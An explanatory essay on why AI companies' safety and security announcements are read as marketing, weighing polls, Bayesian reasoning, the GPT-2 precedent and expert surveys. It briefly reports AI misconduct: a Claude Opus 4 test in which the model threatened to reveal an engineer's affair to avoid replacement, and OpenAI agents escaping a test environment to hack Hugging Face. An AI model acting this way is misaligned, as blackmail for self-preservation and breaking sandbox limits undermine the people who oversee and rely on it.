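# Why AI companies' safety and security announcements are read as marketing, and what would make them credible

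## What AI companies announce about security, and how far they are trusted

A security disclosure is a company's public statement about a danger, flaw, attack, safeguard or failure connected with its AI models. The companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, often make such statements, and people disagree about how to read them. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public, saying that its skill at breaking into software made it too dangerous to release. The company gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their own systems. Many people believed Anthropic, but many others accused it of advertising, because calling a model too dangerous to release also makes it sound very capable.

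The dispute extends beyond one model to AI companies' warnings in general. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argued that warnings of extinction can also advertise the technology's power. A few days later, Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, called the usual versions of that accusation clearly false. In March, Axios had already acknowledged in *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) that chief executives' gloomy talk might simply be honest.

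### Five kinds of announcement

Security disclosures fall into roughly five kinds, and the grounds for doubting them differ from kind to kind.

A warning is an announcement that a company's own model or technology is dangerous. Examples include the Mythos Preview announcement and the autumn 2026 statements Alexander discusses, in which company leaders suggested that the industry should coordinate to slow AI progress.

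An assurance is an announcement that a model is safe enough, or that a safeguard or policy works. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it presented the model as safe enough to sell with protections it called AI Safety Level 3, which included automatic filters meant to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. As part of this assurance, Anthropic warned that it could no longer rule out, as it had for its earlier models, that the model would give serious help to a person with basic scientific training who wanted to build such a weapon.

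Companies also admit their own failures and their models' misconduct. Many of these admissions appear in system cards, the documents that companies publish with their models to report tests of capability and safety. In the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described a test involving a fictional company. The model read emails implying that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. In many runs, it threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer called off the replacement.

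AI companies also report flaws in other people's software. The most prized finds are zero-day vulnerabilities, which the software's makers don't know about and so haven't fixed. In November 2024 Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a memory error in SQLite, a database engine that runs inside many phones and web browsers. Google's researchers had told the SQLite developers in early October, and the developers fixed the error the same day, before the faulty code reached an official release. Security researchers call this procedure coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the software's maintainers privately and publishes the flaw after a fix or a deadline, which for Google's own team is normally 90 days.

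Finally, companies report attacks by outsiders. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations, and that the AI had carried out 80 to 90 percent of the work. Some security researchers complained that the report contained almost none of the technical traces, such as network addresses and fingerprints of malicious files, that defenders usually use to confirm one another's findings.

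### Why outsiders cannot check most of the claims

That complaint applies well beyond the one report. Testing a claim that a model is dangerous requires access to the model, so a company that withholds a model because it is dangerous also withholds most of the evidence for the danger. Even if the secrecy is justified, outsiders are no better informed. Partner organisations with early access can check something, but the company picks the partners and sets the terms on which they use the model.

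A company that has found a thousand zero-day vulnerabilities cannot responsibly publish them before maintainers have fixed them, because attackers would read the list too. So when the claim gets the most attention, nobody outside the company can count the flaws or judge how serious they are. Outsiders can check more once the fixes are public. For example, anyone can now read the SQLite fix in its public code. Reports of attacks seldom become easier to check, because the evidence sits in the company's private logs, the victims usually want to stay anonymous, and the attribution to a particular government may rest on material that the company will never release.

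When a company says that nobody can get past the safeguards on a released model, outsiders can test the claim by attacking them. One success refutes it, but a hundred failures show only that those hundred attacks failed. The company's own figure for how often its safeguards hold depends on which attacks its staff thought to try.

A company chooses its tests, when to announce the results and how to word them, and these choices can mislead readers even if nobody lies. Suppose a model fails a hacking exercise when it has ten minutes and no tools, but passes when it has a day and a full set of tools. A company that wants to reassure readers can report the failure, and one that wants to alarm them can report the success. Either can publish its finding on the day of a product launch or in the week of a vote on regulation. The same experiment might be described as "the model can take over a corporate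 network" or as "the model took over a small simulated network with no defenders". Trusting the staff to be honest is therefore not enough reason to trust the impression their announcement gives.

### How far an announcement should move a belief

Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, states how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, that is, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

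new odds = prior odds × P(announcement if true) / P(announcement if false)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. It compares how probable the announcement would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, which is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. If a company with a dangerous model would issue a warning 90% of the time, and a company without one would issue the same warning 75% of the time because warnings attract attention, then a warning multiplies the reader's odds by 0.90/0.75 = 1.2. The new odds are 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.30, so the probability rises by about three percentage points, to 0.30/1.30, or about 23%.

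If an independent laboratory then tests the model, using a test that comes out positive for 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, the ratio for a positive result is 9. The new odds that the model is dangerous are 0.25 × 9 = 2.25, which is a probability of 2.25/3.25, or about 69%. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic works the same way for any figures. The dispute over marketing is about the bottom half of the ratio for a company's warning, which is the chance that the company would issue it if the model were harmless. People who call the warnings advertising think a company would issue them whether or not they were true, while people who believe them think a company with a harmless model would have kept quiet. Which of them is right depends partly on how much a false announcement would have harmed the company, a question economists study in their work on costly signals.

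If a company would have made an announcement whether or not it was true, the ratio is 1 and the reader's estimate stays at 20%. Critics sometimes go further and treat the charge of advertising as evidence that the announcement is false. The rule supports that only if the ratio is below 1, meaning that companies with harmless models issue warnings more readily than companies with dangerous ones. This could happen if, for instance, a company with a dangerous model kept silent for fear of regulators, but critics would have to argue for it separately.

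The ratio also varies with the kind of announcement. Nearly every company that sells a model describes it as safe enough to sell, so a bare assurance has a ratio close to 1. An admission has a higher ratio because a company has little reason to invent a failure of its own, although it may still choose which failures to admit and how serious to make them sound. A report of a software flaw has a modest ratio on the day of publication and a far higher one once the fix is public. Repeating a warning adds very little evidence, since whatever led the company to issue it the first time will lead it to issue it again.

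Two readers can also agree on the ratio and still disagree about the model. The warning that raises the doubter's estimate from 20% to 23% raises the estimate of a reader who starts at 80% to about 83%. Each may reasonably feel that the announcement changed nothing, so the mixed reception of Mythos Preview does not by itself show that one camp reasoned badly.

A company's sincerity about a danger is distinct from whether the danger is real. A company may sincerely believe that its model is dangerous and be mistaken, and a marketing department may exploit a real danger. Sincerity makes an announcement more credible only because sincere people seldom announce what they believe to be false, and a poor test can still mislead them.

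### What the public believes, and whom it trusts

Polls give a rough measure of how people have responded. The most useful figures come from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of American adults released on 30 September, shortly after a round of public warnings about rogue AI agents. It found that 73% were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) "that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival". Only 3% had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies and 21% had some, while 74% had "not so much" (29%) or none at all (45%).

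The two majorities, 73% and 74%, add up to 147%, so at least 47% of the respondents both worry about human survival and have little or no trust in the people who run the AI companies. Those people are also the most prominent ones announcing the danger.

How many people say they fear the danger depends a good deal on how the question is worded. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at one in a hundred can truthfully say they are somewhat concerned about what AI "could potentially" do. Stronger wording produces smaller numbers. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026, in which 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI and only 6% placed AI among their top two issues. In a Morning Consult survey of 1,048 adults on 6 May, reported in *The AI Trust Report*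 (Laughlin, 2026), 20% agreed that there was a real risk of AI companies' products causing the end of human civilisation. Wording probably accounts for more of the gap between these results and Quinnipiac's than timing does. Both polls came before the autumn's warnings, but so did a YouGov poll in December 2025, which used wording much closer to Quinnipiac's and found that 77% were concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity.

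The December figure is also evidence against the idea that the companies persuaded the public to fear AI during 2026. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, took a Politico poll from September to mean that most Americans believed what AI leaders told them about the destruction of humanity. Some may have, but YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in September 2026, reported that the share of liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups had access to the same corporate warnings, so something else, most likely party politics, must have contributed to the difference.

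People's fear of AI also has other sources. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes a Minnesota truck driver who mentioned the film *Terminator*. It reports a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, held from 24 to 28 September 2026 with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and about four in ten trusted neither political party on AI.

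The largest survey on trust was commissioned by an AI company, Anthropic (2026), for which YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over online between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies with decisions about the development and use of AI, the lowest share for any institution listed. State and local government got 19%, the federal government and international bodies 20% each, and independent experts 43%. Anthropic gives a national sampling error of only 0.6 points, but that does not account for YouGov's panellists having signed themselves up. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) excludes all polls of such opt-in panels for that reason. It cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, against 3% when the Pew Research Center put the question to a randomly recruited panel. Quinnipiac,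 by contrast, reached the 1,397 adults in its March poll on AI by calling randomly generated telephone numbers. The 15% figure is therefore less reliable than its sample size suggests, though Anthropic had no commercial reason to exaggerate the distrust.

Other pollsters, with other questions, found much the same thing:

| Source | When and whom | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026, US adults | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 74% little or none |
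| Anthropic | November–December 2025, 51,993 people aged 16 and over | Trust AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used | 15% yes |
| Laughlin | 6 May 2026, 1,048 US adults | AI companies' leaders are generally credible and trustworthy | 12% agree |

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed US adults between 17 and 23 February. According to the University of Georgia's summary, *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact*, 59% had little or no confidence that American companies could develop AI responsibly, and 67% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate it. Gallup (2026) asked about businesses in general and found that 27% of people trusted them a lot or some to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that most people in Britain also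 have a negative opinion of AI firms, though they rate tobacco and gambling firms much lower.

Some of this distrust has causes other than the warnings, since it is older than most of them. In an August 2023 YouGov poll listed by the advocacy group Public Citizen, 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves. People also distrust executives with very different messages. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a CNBC poll from August that asked more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 which of nine named executives they trusted to act responsibly on AI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft did best, trusted by 35%. More than two-thirds distrusted Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has issued some of the gravest warnings. Common Dreams reports that more than two-thirds also distrusted Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, who has complained that low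 American trust in AI is helping China to win. Many people also hardly know the companies. In Laughlin's figures, about three quarters of Americans had no opinion of Anthropic, so an answer about "the leaders of AI companies" may reflect a feeling about rich technology executives more than a judgement on anything they have announced.

A person can consistently fear AI and distrust the companies building it. They may think AI is dangerous on other grounds and treat the companies' statements as almost no evidence either way. They may also fully believe the warnings and trust the companies less because of them, since a leader who says a product might kill everyone and keeps building it gives the public a fair reason for distrust. People in either position would probably want someone outside the companies to do the checking, and there is public support for this. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported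 requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% were opposed. When Anthropic asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 47% put legal liability for harm among their top three answers, and 29% chose independent watchdogs with real power.

No pollster seems to have asked the public directly whether the companies' warnings are sincere or promotional, so the share of Americans who regard them as a sales pitch is unknown. YouGov came fairly close on 13 November 2026 with *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), but a person can think an executive untrustworthy in general and still believe a particular warning. Morning Consult's survey in May came closer. Thirteen percent agreed that AI companies were sincerely interested in limiting the potential harms of their products, and also 13% that they were upfront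 about limitations and risks. These figures are low, but even the most popular positive statement, that the companies make information easier to access, got only 31%. Thirty-three percent agreed that the companies "dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about AI risks", which is a complaint about too little warning. The survey listed sixteen criticisms of AI companies, but exaggerating the danger was not among them.

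## The view that warnings of danger are marketing

People who read the warnings as advertising usually point first to the companies' financial interests. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were both considering selling shares to the public. Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, reasoned that the most valuable companies in history had to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing could seem more powerful than a machine able to cause human extinction. He wrote that if AI can end civilisation, it can surely handle some of a customer's work emails.

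Critics often combine this claim with three others. Jones (2026) makes all four in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, a short article for the British campaign Pull the Plug. Jones argues that technology executives raise alarms to make AI look powerful, that talk of extinction may cover for everyday harms such as copyright theft and bias, that companies may call for regulation to hinder their rivals, and that earlier alarms came to nothing. Any of these claims could be true while the others are false, and none implies that AI is harmless. Jones calls the existential threat "very real" and complains that exaggeration makes it harder to take seriously.

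### Danger as an advertisement for power

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" in 2021. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), an essay by the socialist writer Richard Seymour, quotes Vinsel's definition of the term as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Critics engage in criti-hype when they accept a company's inflated account of its product and complain about the product's terrible power, which spreads that account further, even though the critics may have nothing to sell.

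Other writers applied the idea to the companies themselves. In 2023 the journalist Brian Merchant discussed a column titled "Afraid of AI? The startups selling it want you to be" with Tech Policy Press. A Vice podcast about Vinsel's word included a joke that people tell tales of technological ruin "when they're selling something". By October 2026 Jones was defining criti-hype as "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech". Vinsel's definition describes an effect of criticism, while Jones's includes a purpose. A reader who confuses the two definitions can mistake evidence of an effect for evidence of a motive.

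Critics had a specific case to point to after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. The next day, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that Anthropic had tested the model with sandboxing, a standard protective barrier, turned off. He added that freely downloadable models could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than its recent predecessors. "To a certain degree, I feel that we were played," he wrote. These objections, which a later section examines, are reasons to think that Anthropic exaggerated, but they don't show that it did so for profit, since people also exaggerate out of alarm.

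Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went further and suggested a motive for Anthropic's warnings. According to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, he granted that some of the safety concerns were real. But he said that if a company wanted to keep AI in its own hands because it considered itself trustworthy, "fear-based marketing is probably the most effective way to justify that". He compared Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb, tells you it is about to fall on your head, and offers to sell you a shelter for $100 million, but only if they pick you as a customer.

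Altman knows the industry from the inside, but he also competes with Anthropic and had reason to belittle its announcement whether or not he believed it. He has issued such warnings himself. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* cites a 2015 blog post in which he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 he signed a statement on the risk of extinction, as did Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. If warnings are marketing whenever the speaker has something to sell, Altman's are suspect too.

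Set out as an argument, the claim runs as follows:

1. People who hear that a product could cause a catastrophe conclude that it is very powerful.
2. Investors and customers pay more for a product they believe to be very powerful.
3. Therefore a warning of catastrophe tends to raise what they will pay.

The first premise fits some warnings better than others. The skill that made Mythos Preview dangerous was also one customers would pay for, since a model that finds security flaws for attackers can also find them for defenders. Warnings of extinction are mostly about AI escaping human control, and businesses have little use for an assistant that may ignore instructions. Such a warning can still impress an investor who expects the company to solve the problem.

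Whether the second premise holds depends on the audience. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* reported in spring 2026 that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and that in 2025 opponents had blocked or delayed 48 data centre projects worth over $150 billion. Altman himself thought the gloomy talk had not helped. Fear therefore looks like a poor way to win over the general public, though it may work on investors or security departments. A later section covers the evidence on valuations.

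Even if both premises are true, they show only that a warning helps sales. To show that a company issued the warning for that reason, a critic must also show that without the commercial benefit the company would have kept quiet or spoken more mildly. Evidence for this could include an internal marketing plan, testimony from the staff who drafted the warning, or a record of warnings that stopped whenever they threatened sales. These critics offer no such evidence. For example, The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* sets Anthropic's predictions beside the record sums that AI companies are raising, but the companies would be raising that money whether or not they meant what they said.

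Some critics do not allege a motive. Serazio calls the warnings part of the sales pitch "intentional or not". Seymour wrote his Jacobin essay in response to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about extinction, and Evan Hubinger, a senior colleague who backed him up. Seymour accepts in the essay that both men believe what they say. A few days earlier on X, he had called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" and accused the industry of using it "as a PR game", according to Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026). The evidence in his essay supports the milder view he takes there.

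Seymour also argues that the warnings are false. He says a language model has no more goals than a thermostat does. In his view, researchers describe its regular behaviour as if it had goals, then wrongly treat those goals as causes that could produce new ones, such as self-preservation. If he is right, one route to catastrophe looks less likely, but software can do damage without having goals in any deep sense. Leigh Phillips, who wrote the reply in Jacobin, points to the OpenAI agents that broke out of a test environment in 2026 and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, despite explicit instructions to stay off the web.

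### Talk of extinction and present harms

Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained to the Associated Press in September 2026 that people were discussing existential risk again "while deprioritizing a number of other safety-critical risks that exist today" (*Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). Her example was military AI, which already helps to kill people. She thought Silicon Valley was more comfortable with unproven threats than with questions about surveillance, hacking incidents or the environmental effects of data centres.

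The complaint is several years old. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the line "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" from a 2023 editorial in the journal Nature. In Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender accuses the companies of pointing "over here" to keep people from noticing environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers.

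*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the argument from articles and blog posts of this kind. The first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second is that talk with these effects distracts people from dealing with the harms AI causes today. The conclusion is that talk of existential risk is a distraction.

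Swoboda and colleagues found little support for either premise. The success of ChatGPT explains the rise in investment more simply than fear does. Executives in industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played risks down. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Attention to one danger can also increase attention to another. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. Cleaning biased training data, for instance, may do nothing to prevent extinction. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk. Several of their replies also show only that nobody has demonstrated an effect, not that there is none.

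*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports a more direct test. In three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, some people read five news items about AI as an existential threat, others read five about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. Everyone then rated the dangers. The existential items raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Whichever items they had read, people still rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and rated the immediate harms as more likely.

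One result did suggest a distraction effect. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential items rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple hypotheses. In the larger third experiment, the estimated difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction.

The experiments don't address much of Shoker's complaint. A participant can rate every danger highly, but a legislature has limited time and a newspaper has limited space. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to regulators' attention, research funding and political agendas.

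Events in 2026 also make it harder to separate present harms from future ones. In a July letter, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked for ways to slow development, and Fortune (2026) connects the letter to reports that two OpenAI models had escaped a test environment. Uncontrolled hacking, which Shoker lists among the neglected subjects, set off the talk of catastrophe in this case.

### Rules that only large companies can meet

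Regulatory capture means that rules come to serve the companies they regulate, for instance by shutting out competitors. The best-known accusation of this sort came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's chief adviser on AI. He wrote on X on 14 October 2025 that Anthropic was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks was answering a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Both sides had allies with money at stake. Fortune (2025) reported that Reid Hoffman, whose firm has invested in Anthropic, defended it as "one of the good guys".

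Some critics argue that warnings of danger protect large companies from competition. They reason that warnings make lawmakers more willing to pass safety rules, and that complying costs a large company about as much as a small one, so the rules burden the small company more. A compliance cost of $5 million is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion a year, but half the revenue of one that takes in $10 million.

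How well this works depends on the wording of the law. California largely exempted small companies from SB 53, a 2025 law that Anthropic had endorsed, and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The bill that Newsom vetoed also focused on the largest models, and he criticised it for ignoring the risks of smaller ones. Sacks's worry applies more to rules without such thresholds, or to rules that require developers to control every copy of a model, which is impossible once they have published it for free download.

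The warnings have also not reliably led to new rules. According to ABC News, President Trump responded to the warnings of September 2026 by rejecting new regulation and calling talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX". The warnings could still have been a failed strategy to bring about regulation, but Anthropic's lobbying for state laws is poor evidence of that, because a company that sincerely feared its technology would lobby for them too.

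The capture argument is also hard to reconcile with the claim that talk of extinction is a distraction. Sacks thinks the warnings lead to too much regulation, while many who call them a distraction think they help companies avoid regulation. Both could be right only if companies were using the warnings to get mild rules about the future instead of strict rules about the present. A critic who believes this would have to show which stricter rules lawmakers gave up.

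### GPT-2 and the false alarm

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It could continue a prompt for a page or more in fairly natural English, although it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. On familiar subjects, about half its attempts were reasonable. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would withhold the full model, the training data and the training code "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model.

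OpenAI's announcement listed four malicious uses: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and spam or phishing. It did not mention extinction. OpenAI called its decision an experiment, admitted that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and expected others to reproduce the model before long. It wanted to allow time for a discussion of what AI researchers should publish. The post ended with an invitation to apply for a job at OpenAI.

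Much of the press shortened OpenAI's warnings about GPT-2 to "too dangerous to release". The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* quoted that phrase from the coverage and urged OpenAI to publish everything. EFF, a digital rights group, thought the risks deserved debate but objected to OpenAI's hinting at dangers without backing them up. People were already accusing OpenAI of seeking hype, and KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) discussed the accusation within weeks. Its author, a former OpenAI intern, had spent part of 2016 searching an earlier system's output for a single plausible sentence, and was shocked by how well GPT-2 wrote.

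OpenAI then released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages, with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. In August OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It also described research at Cornell University in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had helped select the samples, however. In later Cornell tests, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility and the 774-million version scored 6.72. OpenAI became more inclined to release the full model because it was barely more convincing than the version already public.

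OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" with the final release. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, but nobody had caught any doing so. OpenAI admitted that it could not know of every threat, and said it expected misuse to become more likely as machine-written text grew more reliable and coherent.

The worry about GPT-2 itself now looks excessive, since anyone has been able to download the full model since 2019 and no known disaster has been traced to it. The broader worry, that machines would make deceptive writing easier to produce, has held up better. In May 2024 OpenAI announced that it had shut down five covert influence operations that were using its much stronger models, for example to write comments and articles, though it did not think the models had helped them reach a much larger audience. *Prioritization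 of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, found that 22.1% put disinformation and influence among their top three concerns for 2025 to 2030, the third-highest share among 24 risks. The survey measures concern rather than harm, but it suggests that OpenAI picked a real problem and announced it too early.

People still cite GPT-2 because the story resembles that of Mythos Preview, and partly has the same cast. Amodei and Clark were among the authors of the 2019 announcement, and both went on to help found Anthropic. The argument that critics draw from it has these steps:

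1. OpenAI warned that the full GPT-2 was too risky to release, and its release did no serious harm.
2. Later warnings come from the same kind of company, and in part from the same people.
3. When someone's alarms come to nothing, the next one deserves less belief.
4. Therefore later warnings, including the one about Mythos Preview, deserve less belief.

Bayes' rule supports the third step, within limits. Suppose there are two kinds of company, and both warn about 90% of their dangerous models. A careful company also warns about 10% of its harmless models, and a careless one about 75%. A reader who thinks a company is equally likely to be either kind, and that a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, should raise that chance to about 35% after a warning. If the reader then learns that an earlier warning from the same company concerned a harmless model, the probability that the company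 is careless rises from 50% to 0.75/(0.75 + 0.10), or about 88%. A new warning should then raise the chance of danger from 20% to only about 25%, so the false alarm makes the warning much weaker evidence of danger but does not make it evidence of safety.

Phillips makes the same point with the fable of the boy who cried wolf, in which the wolf eventually comes. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, overpopulation and resource depletion among the disasters that people expected to end civilisation, but accepts that each prediction must still be judged on its own reasoning. Some of the failures that critics cite were optimistic predictions rather than alarms. Jones mentions Bill Gates's forecast that spam would disappear within two years and Mark Zuckerberg's promises about the metaverse. These are evidence that technology executives exaggerate, but mostly about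 how well things will go.

Most warnings of extinction are harder to judge because they have not yet had time to prove wrong. Outsiders could judge the GPT-2 warning within a few years because it concerned a particular model, which OpenAI eventually let everyone try. Fortune counted Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable departure or mass statement over safety at the leading AI companies since 2023, and people may reasonably tire of such warnings. But Hubinger estimated a greater than 10% chance of extinction within the next decade, and nothing that happened in the following three months could refute that. If he meant a figure not far above 10%, he thought humanity would most likely survive to 2036.

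## The view that the warnings are sincere

In October 2026 Alexander set out to refute three of the critics' claims, namely that the warnings are advertising, a distraction, or a bid for rules that shut out rivals. He is a psychiatrist and blogger who has written about AI risk for over a decade. He isn't a neutral party, since he helped the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI may destroy humanity. His argument has three parts:

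1. AI experts with no ties to the big companies are as worried as the people inside them.
2. The company leaders who issue the warnings said the same things before they had companies.
3. As a corporate plot, the warnings would be "incredibly dumb".

### Experts outside the companies

Alexander's main evidence about the outside experts is a survey that Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group, has run with colleagues four times since 2016. The 2024 round drew responses from 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Alexander writes that most were academics with no company affiliation. Over half of the respondents saw at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered, and 72% wanted AI safety research to get higher priority.

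*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2023 round, which used almost the same questions. Each participant answered one of three versions of the extinction question, assigned at random. When the question asked only about "future AI advances", 47% of participants put the chance at 10% or more. When it added "within the next 100 years", 41% did. When it named human inability to control AI as the cause, 51% did, and the median answer rose from 5% to 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the narrower question should not have drawn higher answers. The participants were probably giving rough impressions, and whether "over half" of them put the chance at 10% or more depends on the wording.

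The wording also covers both literal extinction and permanent loss of power. Grace concedes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that nobody knows how much of the probability participants meant for each, and that the share for extinction may be low.

Only 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited in 2023 took part, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. Self-selection can have a very large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a median of about 50% on a similar question, compared with 5% among Grace's researchers. To limit this bias, Grace paid participants and mentioned only "the future of AI progress" in the invitation. Participants who had given the subject little or no thought also had the same 5% median as everyone else. This is good support for the median but weaker support for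 Alexander's figure, the share above 10%, because a modest surplus of worried participants could raise that share without moving the median.

Some participants disliked the survey's questions. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told Scientific American that he regretted taking part because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would come about (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey, found that many AI experts knew little about the basic concepts of AI safety. If so, the 5% estimate is not very well informed, whether readers take it as grounds for worry or for reassurance.

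The survey's funding also has some connection to the companies. Grace and colleagues name Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as their funders, and the main donors to those bodies, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic. Grace replies that much of the money went on paying participants to reduce bias. Anyone can download the anonymised answers and check the analysis.

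Independent researchers agree with the companies that the danger deserves attention, but mostly did not agree that it was close. AI Impacts reports that researchers in industry and in academia both gave medians of at least 5%, which supports Alexander's view of ordinary researchers. The companies' leaders, however, have gone further and warned of dangers within a few years. In 2023 the researchers' combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. More of them wanted AI progress to speed up (39%) than to slow down (35%), and 55% thought that people's concerns about future risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that the vast majority of its experts' forecasts "fall far short" of what company leaders were saying about imminent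 superintelligence.

Alexander also points to the three men who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI full time, and put the chance of it destroying humanity between 10% and 50%. Yoshua Bengio began campaigning the same year and spoke of a possible "catastrophic impact". Yann LeCun says he isn't worried. Alexander notes that LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company, so the one of the three with the most to gain from AI sales is playing down the danger. Hinton is less of an outsider than Alexander suggests, because he worked at Google for a decade, but he had left by the time he issued his warnings.

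### What the leaders said before they had companies

Alexander's best-documented case is Dario Amodei. A 62-page transcript dated 27 October 2013 records Amodei debating strategy with a group that included Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety. At the time, OpenAI and Anthropic did not exist, and Amodei did not work in technology. Joining the debate shows that he was interested in the danger early on, more than that he had a settled view of it.

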